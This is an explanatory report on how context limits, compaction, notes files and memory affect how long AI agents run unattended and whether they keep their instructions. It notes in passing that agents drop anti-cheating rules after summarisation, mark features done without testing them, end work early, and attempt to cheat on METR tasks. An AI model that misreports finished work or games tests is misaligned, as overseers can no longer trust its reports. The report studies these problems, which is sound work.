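# How context limits, compaction and persistent memory affect how long AI agents work on their own

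## What a context window is and how it can end an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools let it read and edit files, run commands or search the web. The software that runs the loop and controls what text the model receives is called the harness. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often a word or part of one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. A long task can produce several times more text than the window holds, so developers have built ways for agents to continue past the limit. Harnesses replace the history with a summary (called compaction), and agents keep notes in files or save information for later sessions. These methods affect how long an agent can work without a person. They may also affect safety, because agents that had to stop when their windows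 filled went back to their users.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a loop. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a request to use a tool or a message for the user. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the call, adds the request and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model writes a message with no tool request, which may report finished work or ask a question. Control then returns to the user.

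Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the same cycle for Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Anthropic calls each trip round the loop a "turn", whereas OpenAI uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the reply. For clarity, a step here means one trip round the loop, and a run means everything between a human input and the agent's next stop. A session is one continuous conversation, which may hold many runs.

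The model keeps nothing from one step to the next. Codex sends the full history with every request, so the agent works from the text in its prompt and whatever it can find again by opening files.

### How the window fills

Text accumulates in the context window unless the harness removes it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit covers everything in the request, including tool descriptions and results, as well as the reply the model is generating and its reasoning.

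Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and user request, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results. A 200,000-token window has room for another 190,000 tokens, so it fills after 95 steps. A million-token window fills after 495. In general, a window of W tokens fills after (W − S)/g steps, where S is the number of tokens at the start and g is the number added per step. Real growth is less even, because one large file or one command with long output can add thousands of tokens in one step. If an agent adds 10,000 tokens per step, the 200,000-token window fills after 19 steps.

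Long tasks can overflow some context windows. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents on tests such as ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch, and PostTrainBench, where it must train a small language model. A single run on either test produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, which is too many for a 200,000-token window but often fits in a million-token one. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at 380,000 tokens or fewer because runs with their million-token models would rarely have reached a higher threshold.

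A leading model's context window is now usually a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Anthropic gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and its other recent models, and 200,000 for older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) model card gives up to a million, and International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reports the same size for the newer and stronger Carbon. Most of the growth had happened by May 2024. By then, according to an industry scientist quoted in TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*, GPT-4 had gone from 16,000 tokens to 128,000, Claude from 100,000 to 200,000, and Gemini from 32,000 to a million. Carbon's window is no larger than the one Google offered two and a half years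 earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since caught up.

### What happened when the window was full

Before compaction was common, a full context window did not always stop an agent's work, and the outcome depended on the software. According to *Understanding the context window*, an older version of Anthropic's documentation, requests too large for the window produced an error starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while earlier models silently cut the text to fit. Chat interfaces could also drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones.

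Builders of agents used similar shortcuts. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that deleted the oldest messages, outdated tool results or stretches of past reasoning, on the assumption that age or type shows what is safe to remove. One engineer's notes, *Building an internal agent*, describe a first version that deleted old tool results until there was enough room to continue. It worked poorly, but the agents ran out of space so seldom that for a while this hardly mattered. According to the same notes, an agent with a full window must either give up or compact its context.

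If a full context window causes an error, the work stops, and somebody has to shorten the input or open a new session and explain the task again. How often people opened a new session is unknown, since the vendors' documents give no count. If the system silently cuts text instead, the agent keeps working but loses the oldest text first, which may include the original request and any limits the user placed on it. So even in the early period, only some designs required the user to step in when the window filled.

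Codex is the best-dated example of the change from manual to automatic compaction. OpenAI released the command-line version in April 2025, and in an early implementation the user had to type /compact to have the history summarised. Bolin reports that by January 2026 Codex did this automatically whenever the token count passed a set limit. So sometime in those nine months, Codex stopped needing a person to act before it could continue past a full context window.

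For the other main coding agents, it is harder to date the change than to show that it happened. In May 2026 Chen and colleagues described compaction as a routine part of long tasks and no longer a last resort. By October Salle and colleagues had listed Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode as products that mostly handle a nearly full window by summarising, typically at 90–95% of capacity. With the 200,000-token window in the example above, an agent would reach a 90% threshold after 85 steps. The claim that agents lost a checkpoint in a particular month would rest on one product's history, which gives only a rough date.

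A full context window can still stop an agent that doesn't use compaction. If a developer sends a current Claude model more text than its window holds, the request fails with a message that the prompt is too long. If the window fills while a recent model is writing, the reply breaks off partway. Compaction keeps an agent from reaching the window's limit.

### How a run ends

Running out of context is only one of the ways in which a run can end:

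- The agent judges the task done. The harness recognises this by the missing tool request, so unless the developer has added a check of the result, a mistaken judgement ends the run just as a correct one does.
- The agent asks a question, for instance about an unclear requirement or a missing password. Developers can block this: one of Anthropic's permission settings, meant for unattended agents, denies the tool through which the agent puts questions to the user.
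- The user interrupts.
- The run meets a limit on time, money or steps. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours. Anthropic's software lets a developer cap the number of steps or the dollars spent, but sets neither cap by default. The engineer behind *Building an internal agent* kept a cap on tool calls even after adding compaction, to stop agents from "spinning out".
- The context is full and the harness has no means of making room.

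Crashes, network failures and refusals by the model also end runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data, names only the first three items on the list when it explains what stops Claude Code. The documentation for Anthropic's harness defines five result types for how a run ends: success, the step limit, the spending limit, an error during execution, and repeated failure to produce output in a required format. There is no separate type for a full context window, as one would expect when compaction is automatic, but this doesn't show how often full windows used to end runs.

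An agent can also stop to wait for the user's approval, however large its context window is. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so somebody who wants it to work unattended for an hour has to relax that setting first.

### Four measures of length

The statement that an agent "worked for five hours" can mean quite different things, and arguments about memory tend to slide between them.

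The simplest measure is clock time, which is how long the agent ran before it stopped. It only loosely indicates how much work got done. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and a harness that splits the job among several agents working in parallel shortens it further. The agent also makes no progress during some of that time. In tests with two open-weight models, Chen and colleagues found that writing summaries took up 26–44% of the total time on average, because the agent sat idle while each summary was written.

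"Tokens used" can mean the text in the context at one moment or all the text the model has processed over the run, and the second is much larger. In the example above, the window is full at 200,000 tokens, but the model has reread the growing history at each of the 95 steps, for a total of about 9.9 million tokens. Filling a million-token window at the same rate brings the total to about 249 million, so a window five times as large means about 25 times as much reading. Bolin notes this quadratic growth and explains how caching, which reuses computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, removes most of the expense. However, caching frees no space in the window, and long contexts still cost money, so an agent with a spending cap may well reach it before the window is full.

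METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, but as Anthropic points out in its usage study, this does not mean that the model ran for five hours. In actual use of Claude Code, 99.9% of runs ended within about 42 minutes. The two figures are compatible because METR's describes the difficulty of tasks in a test without users, while the Claude Code figure is elapsed time in a setting where people interrupt and the agent asks questions.

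The last measure is how long the agent keeps following its task and instructions. It is the hardest of the four to observe, since an agent that has lost an instruction looks as busy as one that has not. In ProgramBench, the opening message contains three rules against cheating. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary left out about one of them on average, but the agents kept building the program. An agent that has lost the rule against copying the original program may never try to copy it, but its context no longer includes an instruction not to. Elapsed time and token count do not reflect this loss.

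How much memory affects the length of runs depends on how often a full context window ends them. If most runs end because the agent finishes, asks a question or reaches a cap, better memory will lengthen only the few that would otherwise have filled the window, though it might still change how well the agent follows its instructions along the way. A full window acted as a safeguard only if it filled before anything else stopped the agent, the harness halted the run instead of silently dropping old text, and the person who came back looked at the work before restarting the agent.

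## How agents carry work past a full context window

Besides summarising the history, a harness can delete text that the agent could find again, or start a fresh session from the agent's notes. Products often combine these methods, which differ in what they preserve. For example, one harness may keep the user's exact words while another keeps only the model's account of them.

### Summarising the history

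Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical version of the procedure:

1. Before each step, the harness compares the room left in the window with a reserve. If the window holds C tokens and the history takes up H, compaction starts when C − H falls below the reserve. Li and colleagues gave their smaller model a budget of 64,000 tokens and set the reserve at 10,240, which is also the longest reply they allowed.
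2. The harness adds an instruction to the end of the history asking for a summary of the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, current state and likely next steps.
3. The model writes the summary while it still has the whole history in its window.
4. The harness discards the history. It builds a new prompt from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and the last two steps, which it copies word for word.
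5. The agent takes its next step from the new prompt. When the window fills again, the harness repeats the procedure.

The earlier agent starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per step and reaches its 90% threshold at 180,000. If the summary takes 5,000 tokens and the harness keeps two steps, the agent resumes at 19,000 tokens and has room for about 80 more steps. Cutting the summary to 1,000 tokens would add only two more, so saving space is not a strong reason to keep the summary short.

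The compaction threshold varies. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) reports that Anthropic's API compacts at 150,000 tokens by default and accepts no setting below 50,000. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compacts at 90% of the window by default (UK AISI, *Compaction*). A developer may compact well before the window is full, because models get less accurate as their context grows, even when the information they need is still there (context rot). *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that only Cline gives the model a tool for requesting compaction itself, with an automatic threshold as a backup.

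A more important difference is what stays word for word. In Li and colleagues' formula, the new prompt has no separate place for the user's original request, so the agent knows the request only through the summary. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) and Inspect both keep the task instruction intact. Anthropic's interface summarizes everything, including user messages. If a user's first message contains a constraint, meaning an instruction about how the agent must work or what it must not do, Inspect keeps that sentence through any number of compactions, whereas on Anthropic's interface the constraint survives only if the model includes it in every summary. Developers can replace Anthropic's default summary prompt with one that explicitly instructs the model to include constraints.

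Repeated compaction can also lose details from early in the run. In the procedure that Jiang and colleagues describe, the second summary covers the first summary plus everything since, so those early details are summarised again at each compaction. Inspect avoids some of this loss by leaving an existing summary unchanged and summarising only what came after it.

A summary also mixes facts with plans that the model makes while summarising. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. They also examined 667 summaries written with the prompt of one such system, OpenClaw, and had another model check whether each entry had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. The checking model found no source for 67.7% of the open to-do items, compared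 with 3.4% of the exact identifiers. Both figures are upper bounds, since this model erred towards rejecting entries. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The request was summarised as a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

After compaction, the agent cannot tell which entries in the summary came from a tool and which the model made up while summarising. Developers have tried several remedies. Hermes, another agent, labels each summary as background, not instructions. Gemini CLI makes an extra model call to check whether the summary lost anything critical. Min and Chen filter out entries that have no source, which takes one inexpensive request per compaction. Their filter doesn't count the user's prompt as a source, because their agent still has the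 prompt in full. In a harness that keeps the prompt only in the summary, the same filter could delete the last copy of a user's constraint.

People can read some summaries but not others. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, includes a summary written by Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model, from the task of getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. Composer worked for 170 steps and condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary lists the goal, what the agent had built, which errors it had fixed, what was still broken and where the files were. It includes both observations (the program stopped at a particular address) and guesses (the memory setting may be too small), which a programmer could check.

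Codex used to work from a readable summary too. Bolin reports that it now sends the conversation to a special OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list of items to replace the conversation. One item is an encrypted block meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Users can't read this block to check whether a constraint survived.

### Deleting text instead of rewriting it

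Much of what fills a context window is recoverable state, information the agent can find again outside its context. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured what took up the context of an agent working through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Tool results made up 56% of the tokens and tool calls another 28%.

Tool-output clearing removes old results but keeps the record that the agent made the calls. In Anthropic's version, as He describes it, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens by default. The harness keeps the three most recent results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. It leaves the user's messages and the model's own text unchanged. The agent can reread a file if it needs the contents again. This works less well for other results, since a web page may have changed since the agent first fetched it, and a test that failed once may pass the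 second time. Developers can exempt a tool from clearing if its results would be hard to get back.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, clears old tool outputs before it summarises. Rombaut found that it keeps tool outputs within the most recent 40,000 tokens and replaces older ones with a marker that shows they were cut. It then calls a separate compaction agent, which can run on a cheaper model, to write a summary. In the running example, the agent has about 170,000 tokens of history when it reaches the 90% threshold, and all but the latest 40,000 are old enough to be checked for tool outputs. If tool output makes up 56% of those 130,000 older tokens, clearing that output frees roughly 73,000 tokens, enough for about 36 more steps.

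Clearing undoes part of the saving from caching. Deleting something near the start of a prompt forces the model to process everything after it again, and Nguyen and colleagues put the price of those tokens at five to six times the cached rate. A harness that trims a little at every step would incur this extra cost every time, so SWE-agent, a research agent, has a setting that makes it trim only once every several steps.

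CliffCompaction applies deletion to the whole history and uses no summary. It waits until the context reaches a threshold and then follows fixed rules:

- It keeps the system prompt and the first user message in full, along with the most recent steps.
- It cuts each older passage of the model's reasoning to 300 characters.
- It reduces each older tool call to a signature of up to 150 characters, with the tool's name and essential details such as the file path.
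- It keeps older tool results of up to 500 characters and drops longer ones.
- It throws away whatever an earlier compaction produced.

Under the last rule, which is the unusual one, each compaction keeps only a trimmed version of the most recent stretch of work. During the second stretch, the agent's context contains the trimmed text from the first stretch and the new text from the second. At the next compaction, the harness trims the new text and discards the trimmed text from the first stretch, so the third stretch starts with only the trimmed text from the second. No text is trimmed twice, which prevents errors from building up. However, anything from the first stretch is gone after two compactions unless the agent repeated it during the second stretch.

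Nguyen and colleagues describe this as giving up recall (how much of the past stays available) for precision (how faithful the remaining text is). They argue that a mostly correct summary can do harm because the model treats it as complete and doesn't reopen the files. An obviously incomplete record still shows which calls the agent made, so the agent can make them again. In their tests, the method matched or beat summarisation on task success at lower cost.

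That argument is stronger for facts about code, which the agent can look up, than for what the user said. Nguyen and colleagues write that the method preserves user directives for two windows, but their published pseudocode has rules only for model messages and tool results. Taken literally, the pseudocode drops any user message after the first once it is no longer recent. If a user wrote "don't change the public interface" halfway through a session, that instruction would survive only if the agent had repeated it, because no tool call can retrieve it.

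A harness can remove text from the prompt and still keep it in storage. Inspect keeps the complete history and changes only what it sends to the model. Rombaut found that several products also do this. OpenHands stores each event permanently and adds markers for those the model should no longer receive, OpenCode keeps messages and tool outputs in a database, and Codex writes every session to a log file. Aider, by contrast, overwrites its old messages with the summary. A saved history lets a user resume a session, undo changes or investigate what went wrong. It helps the agent only if the harness lets it search or reload the log, and an agent that has forgotten a constraint has no particular reason to look for it.

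### Training models to compact

A model that has not been trained to summarise its own work may leave out details it needs next. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, released that November, as the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, but does not explain how the training worked. Cursor and academic researchers have published more about this kind of training.

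Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices from successful attempts more likely. An attempt ordinarily has to fit in one context window, but they let it continue through up to three compactions. Each attempt then consists of segments of work and summaries, and gets a single score for whether the agent solved the task. That score applies to everything the model wrote, so training reinforces summaries that led to success and discourages those that led to failure. Li and colleagues chose not to score summaries separately, because a hand-written measure of quality might not reflect which details turn out to matter.

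Splitting an attempt into segments creates two technical problems. First, summaries are much shorter than stretches of work, and some attempts contain more segments than others, so weighting segments equally would give too much influence to attempts with many compactions. Li and colleagues weight tokens equally instead. Second, if every segment is scored as though the attempt ended there, an early summary gets as much credit for the result as the final edit. To correct this, they multiply a segment's credit by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments and γλ is a discount factor slightly below one. With a factor of 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 such tokens gets about 37% of the credit it would otherwise have received. Li and colleagues report better results on two coding benchmarks, and the method is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model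 with 750 billion parameters.

Cursor trains Composer on the same principle. Cassano and Rush compared this approach with a carefully written compaction prompt thousands of tokens long, which produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needs little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. According to Cassano and Rush, the shorter summaries also halved the loss of performance that compaction causes. Cursor's harness adds details to each summary, including the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier compactions.

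Rewarding the final result gives only a vague signal about the quality of any one summary. If an agent compacts its history, takes another 100 steps, compacts again and then fails, the first summary may still have been excellent. Training over many attempts can average out this noise, but the agent learns slowly.

RECAP adds a more direct test, in which a good summary is one that leaves the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. After each compaction, the agent continues from the summary as usual. During training, the same model also processes those later steps with the original history in front of it, and the method compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each next token. Jiang and colleagues call the accumulated difference the behaviour distortion:

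D(m) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | summary m and later steps) ‖ π(· | full history and later steps) ) ]

Here π is the model's probability distribution over the next token, KL measures how far one distribution departs from another, and the sum runs over the tokens the agent writes before the next compaction or the end of the task. The summary receives −D(m) as a reward in addition to the task score. The model with the full history also serves as a teacher for the agent's later steps, moving each token towards what the model would have written without compaction. This requires no extra attempts at the task. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RECAP beat training on the task score alone by just over four percentage points on both a research benchmark and a coding benchmark.

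Neither signal is well suited to teaching a model to preserve constraints. If the scoring program checks only whether the code works, a summary that omits "do not touch the production database" gets the same score as one that includes it. RECAP would penalise the omission only if the rule affected what the model was likely to do before the next compaction, so a rule that becomes relevant 300 steps later could be dropped without penalty. Developers could address this by training on tasks that introduce such rules early and test much later whether the agent still follows them, but the published descriptions of CompactionRL, RECAP and Composer don't mention doing so.

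### Notes files and Anthropic's long-running harness

An agent can also write down what matters in a notes file as it works and reread it later. In November 2025 Anthropic published a harness that relied on such files to build whole web applications over many sessions, each starting with an empty context window. According to Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, the first session gets a different prompt from the others and prepares the project so that an agent with no memory of it can get started quickly.

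This first agent, called the initialiser, creates three files. A guide to the design, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes them as follows:

- `feature_list.json` lists everything the application must do, often more than 200 items, none of which counts as passing at the start.
- `init.sh` is a script that starts the development servers and runs basic tests.
- `claude-progress.txt` is a log in which each agent records what it has done.

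In every later session, a coding agent reads the progress log and the git history (the record of each saved change to the code), picks one unfinished feature, builds and tests it, saves the change and updates the log. The session then ends, and a new agent continues with a fresh context window.

Each part of the harness was designed to address a particular failure. ZenML, which collects case studies of AI systems, lists incomplete features, duplicated work and projects that agents declared finished too early. The guide adds that agents often marked a feature as done without testing it the way a user would. Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to end with several half-built features, and the log and git history show the next agent what already exists. A long list of failing features makes it harder for an agent to conclude that a partly working application is finished.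 Anthropic also gave the agent a tool for operating a web browser so that it could test features as a user would.

The harness also automated restarts, which the user might otherwise have had to do by hand when the context window filled. A script opens each new session and the agent reads the files to learn where the work stands, so it can continue without compaction for as long as features remain on the list.

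In March 2026 Anthropic explained why the November harness had used fresh sessions even though compaction was available. The harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not reduce this enough because the agent continued from a shortened version of the same conversation, whereas a reset gave it a clean start. Resets made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and added delay, and the new agent depended entirely on what the previous one had written down.

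Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this change as an example of how a harness's assumptions about a model's weaknesses can soon go out of date.

The new harness also divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, which the user had to supply in the November version. A generator builds the application in stages, and an evaluator clicks through the result and sends back a list of faults. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished. They communicate through files, so notes now pass between agents as well as between sessions. In one test, which requested a game-making program, the three-agent version cost more than 20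 times as much as a single agent. It produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic also removed the stages and had the evaluator check the work once at the end. It kept the planner, because without one the generator attempted less. Across these versions, better models needed less help with remembering and staying on course, while separate planning and checking remained useful for longer. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's experience with its own models, and the company tested few applications.

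### Memory between sessions

The files in Anthropic's harness belong to one project, but persistent memory (stored information that a later session can read) can also carry lessons and preferences from one task to another. Rombaut found no persistent memory in five of the 13 agents, and four of those five exist mainly to run benchmarks. Products for everyday programming usually have some form of persistent memory and differ mainly in who writes it.

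Users write standing instruction files themselves. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md or a file of their own. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), a programmer's account of working with the tool, describes using the file to record architectural decisions and working agreements that would otherwise need explaining in every conversation. The file is ordinary text, so anyone with access to the project can read, change or delete it, and an agent with permission to edit files may be able to as well. These files become outdated if nobody maintains them. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an instruction to use a workaround that the code no longer needs, which misdirects every later session.

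Instructions kept in a file survive compaction more reliably than chat messages because the harness can reload them from disk. According to Rombaut, Codex restores its initial context after compacting, and Bolin says that context includes the permission rules and the user's standing instructions. A user who puts "never push to the main branch" in the file can therefore expect it to return after each compaction, while the same sentence typed into the conversation may not.

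With a memory tool, the agent decides what to save. Anthropic's tool gives Claude a directory called `/memories`. Claude checks it before starting a task and can create, read, change and delete files in it. The developer provides the storage, and so controls what is kept and for how long. Inspect has a similar tool, and warns the model to save important information when the context nears the compaction threshold. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write rules for itself and store them in the project folder, where people can inspect them. Both load these rules into the system prompt of future sessions, so a mistaken rule has much the same standing as an instruction from the developer.

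Other products save memories without the agent choosing to. In Codex, one model extracts lessons from recent sessions in the background, and another merges them and removes stale ones. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes Anthropic's equivalent, "dreaming", as a separate job that reads the existing memories and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new set of memories without changing the old one. Developers can review the changes before they take effect or have the system apply them automatically, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*.

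Memories are reviewed afterwards because an agent has to decide what to save before it knows what it will need, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on that article, gives examples from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saved notes on every battle, item and character, and had 413 files after 10,000 steps, many of them soon out of date. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategy and tested rules, and got further in the game. In another run, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept going in circles because it trusted the note. Dreaming fixed the error by comparing the note with the original log, which was possible only because the system had saved the full history.

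The table compares the methods by what remains available to the agent.

| Method | Keeps | Loses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | The model's account of the goal, progress and next steps, usually with the last few steps word for word | Anything the summary omits; in some designs the user's exact wording | A model call over the full history, a wait while the model writes, and reprocessing of the new prompt |
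| Self-summarisation with a trained model | The same, often in fewer tokens | Details that training never rewarded, which may include constraints | Reinforcement learning beforehand, then the same as above |
| Tool-output clearing | All messages, and a record of each tool call | Old tool results, some of which the agent can't get back | Repeated tool calls, and reprocessing of text after each deletion |
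| CliffCompaction | The first request, recent steps and short excerpts from the latest stretch of work | Nearly everything older than two compactions | No extra model call; repeated tool calls and some reprocessing |
| Full history on disk | Everything, for people and for later repair | Nothing from storage, but the agent has no access without a search tool | Storage, and privacy risks if logs contain sensitive data |
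| Notes files with fresh sessions | Plans, test status and progress that the agent wrote down | All reasoning and observations that it did not write down | Time spent writing and rereading notes, and a more complex harness |
| Standing instruction files | The user's rules in their original wording | Decisions that nobody added to the file | Space in every session, and regular maintenance |
| Memory tool | Facts and lessons that the agent chose to save | Whatever it judged unimportant at the time | Extra tool calls, and errors that can spread to later sessions |
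| Automatic saving and dreaming | Patterns drawn from many past sessions | Entries that the process treats as duplicate or outdated | Background model use, and human review if the developer wants it |

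## What simple models predict about coherent run length

Three short calculations roughly estimate how far an agent can get once its work no longer fits in the context window. They cover how often the harness compacts the context, how quickly losses build up, and how the chance of success falls on longer tasks. The assumptions behind all three don't hold for real agents, so the numbers are illustrations.

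### Counting compactions

Suppose an agent starts with p tokens in its context and the harness compacts whenever the context reaches a threshold of C tokens. After each compaction, the agent resumes with the same starting text plus a summary of s tokens. The first stretch of work then has room for C − p new tokens, and every later stretch has room for C − p − s. If the whole task produces T new tokens, and T is at least C − p, the number of compactions is

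n = 1 + ⌊(T − (C − p)) / (C − p − s)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. T counts each piece of text once, when it first enters the context, and ignores all the rereading at later steps.

Suppose a task produces 500,000 new tokens, with 10,000 tokens of starting text and 5,000-token summaries. If the agent compacts at 160,000 tokens, the first stretch covers 150,000 new tokens and leaves 350,000. Later stretches cover 145,000 each, so the agent compacts three times. At a threshold of 380,000 it compacts once, and at 900,000 (90% of a million-token window) it never compacts. For a task ten times as long, it compacts 34, 13 and 5 times at these three thresholds.

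Measured counts will differ because summaries and steps vary in size. Agents also use context to reread files after a compaction. If rereading takes 30,000 tokens each time, only 115,000 remain for new work in each stretch after the first at the 160,000-token threshold, and the 500,000-token task needs four compactions instead of three.

The formula works for any T as long as the summary stays small. If the harness instead keeps every old summary and adds a new 5,000-token one at each compaction, the summaries would fill all the available room under the 160,000-token threshold after 30 compactions, or about 2.3 million tokens of work. Inspect, which leaves an existing summary unchanged, could run into this problem on a long enough task unless something trims the old summaries.

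### How losses compound

Suppose each compaction keeps a given rule with probability q, regardless of earlier compactions, and a lost rule never comes back. The rule survives n compactions with probability qⁿ. After n compactions, an agent that started with m rules has lost m(1 − qⁿ) of them on average.

Setting q, the probability that a compaction keeps a rule, to 0.69 roughly matches the finding by Salle and colleagues that the first summary left out about one of three rules. The agent has then lost 0.9 rules after one compaction, 2.0 after three and 2.9 after ten. On the 500,000-token task, lowering the threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 would therefore make the agent lose about one more rule. In a long run with ten compactions, q must be about 0.99 for a rule to have a 90% chance of being kept throughout.

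These figures assume that all rules are equally fragile, which seems unlikely. If two of the three rules survive every compaction and the third survives only 7% of the time, the average survival rate is still 0.69, and the first compaction still loses an average of 0.9 rules. But after ten compactions the agent has lost only one rule. Someone who measures only after the first compaction can't tell this case from the one in which nearly every rule eventually disappears. When rules differ in durability, the fragile ones are lost first and the rate of loss then slows.

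Recovery changes the prediction even more. Let r be the probability that the agent gets a missing rule back during the stretch after a compaction, perhaps by opening a file that contains it. Over many compactions, the chance that the agent has the rule at the end of a stretch settles at

r / (1 − q(1 − r))

With q = 0.69 and r = 0.5, this is 0.76, so the agent has about 2.3 of its three rules however many times it compacts. With r = 0.1, the number falls to 0.8. When r is zero, the agent eventually loses all three rules.

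The value of r depends on where the information is stored. It is high for source code, effectively one for rules in an instruction file that the harness reloads, and close to zero for a rule that exists only in the chat. Recovery can also come too late, as when an agent rereads a rule against deleting a database after it has already deleted it.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar mathematics to whole tasks. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that a task is a long chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the task. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute of work, measured by how long a skilled person would need, the probability of completing a task of length t is

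S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the risk per minute. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, an agent's time horizon at one success rate determines its horizon at every other. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a little over three hours. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, or ratios of 0.17 to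 0.25.

METR obtains both figures by giving each model over a hundred software tasks, fitting a curve for the probability of success against the time each task takes humans, and finding the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The table uses values from METR's data file as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% ranges in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from these values.

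| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if risk were constant | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 95 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 114 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 232 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 124 min | 0.23 |
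| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 110 min | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 186 min (96–402 min) | 336 min | 0.18 |

All six ratios are below 0.32, so the constant-risk model probably overstates how long a task these agents can do reliably. The evidence for any one AI model is weaker. The prediction is inside METR's 80% range for four of the six, at the edge for GPT-5.4 and clearly too high only for Opus 4.6. This comparison ignores the uncertainty in the 50% figures. METR also tested the models on the same tasks, so the six results aren't independent.

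Little comparable data exists for newer models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (5–40 hours) if attempts to cheat count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. It regards neither number as robust and gives no 80% horizon.

### Why the mismatch does not identify memory as the cause

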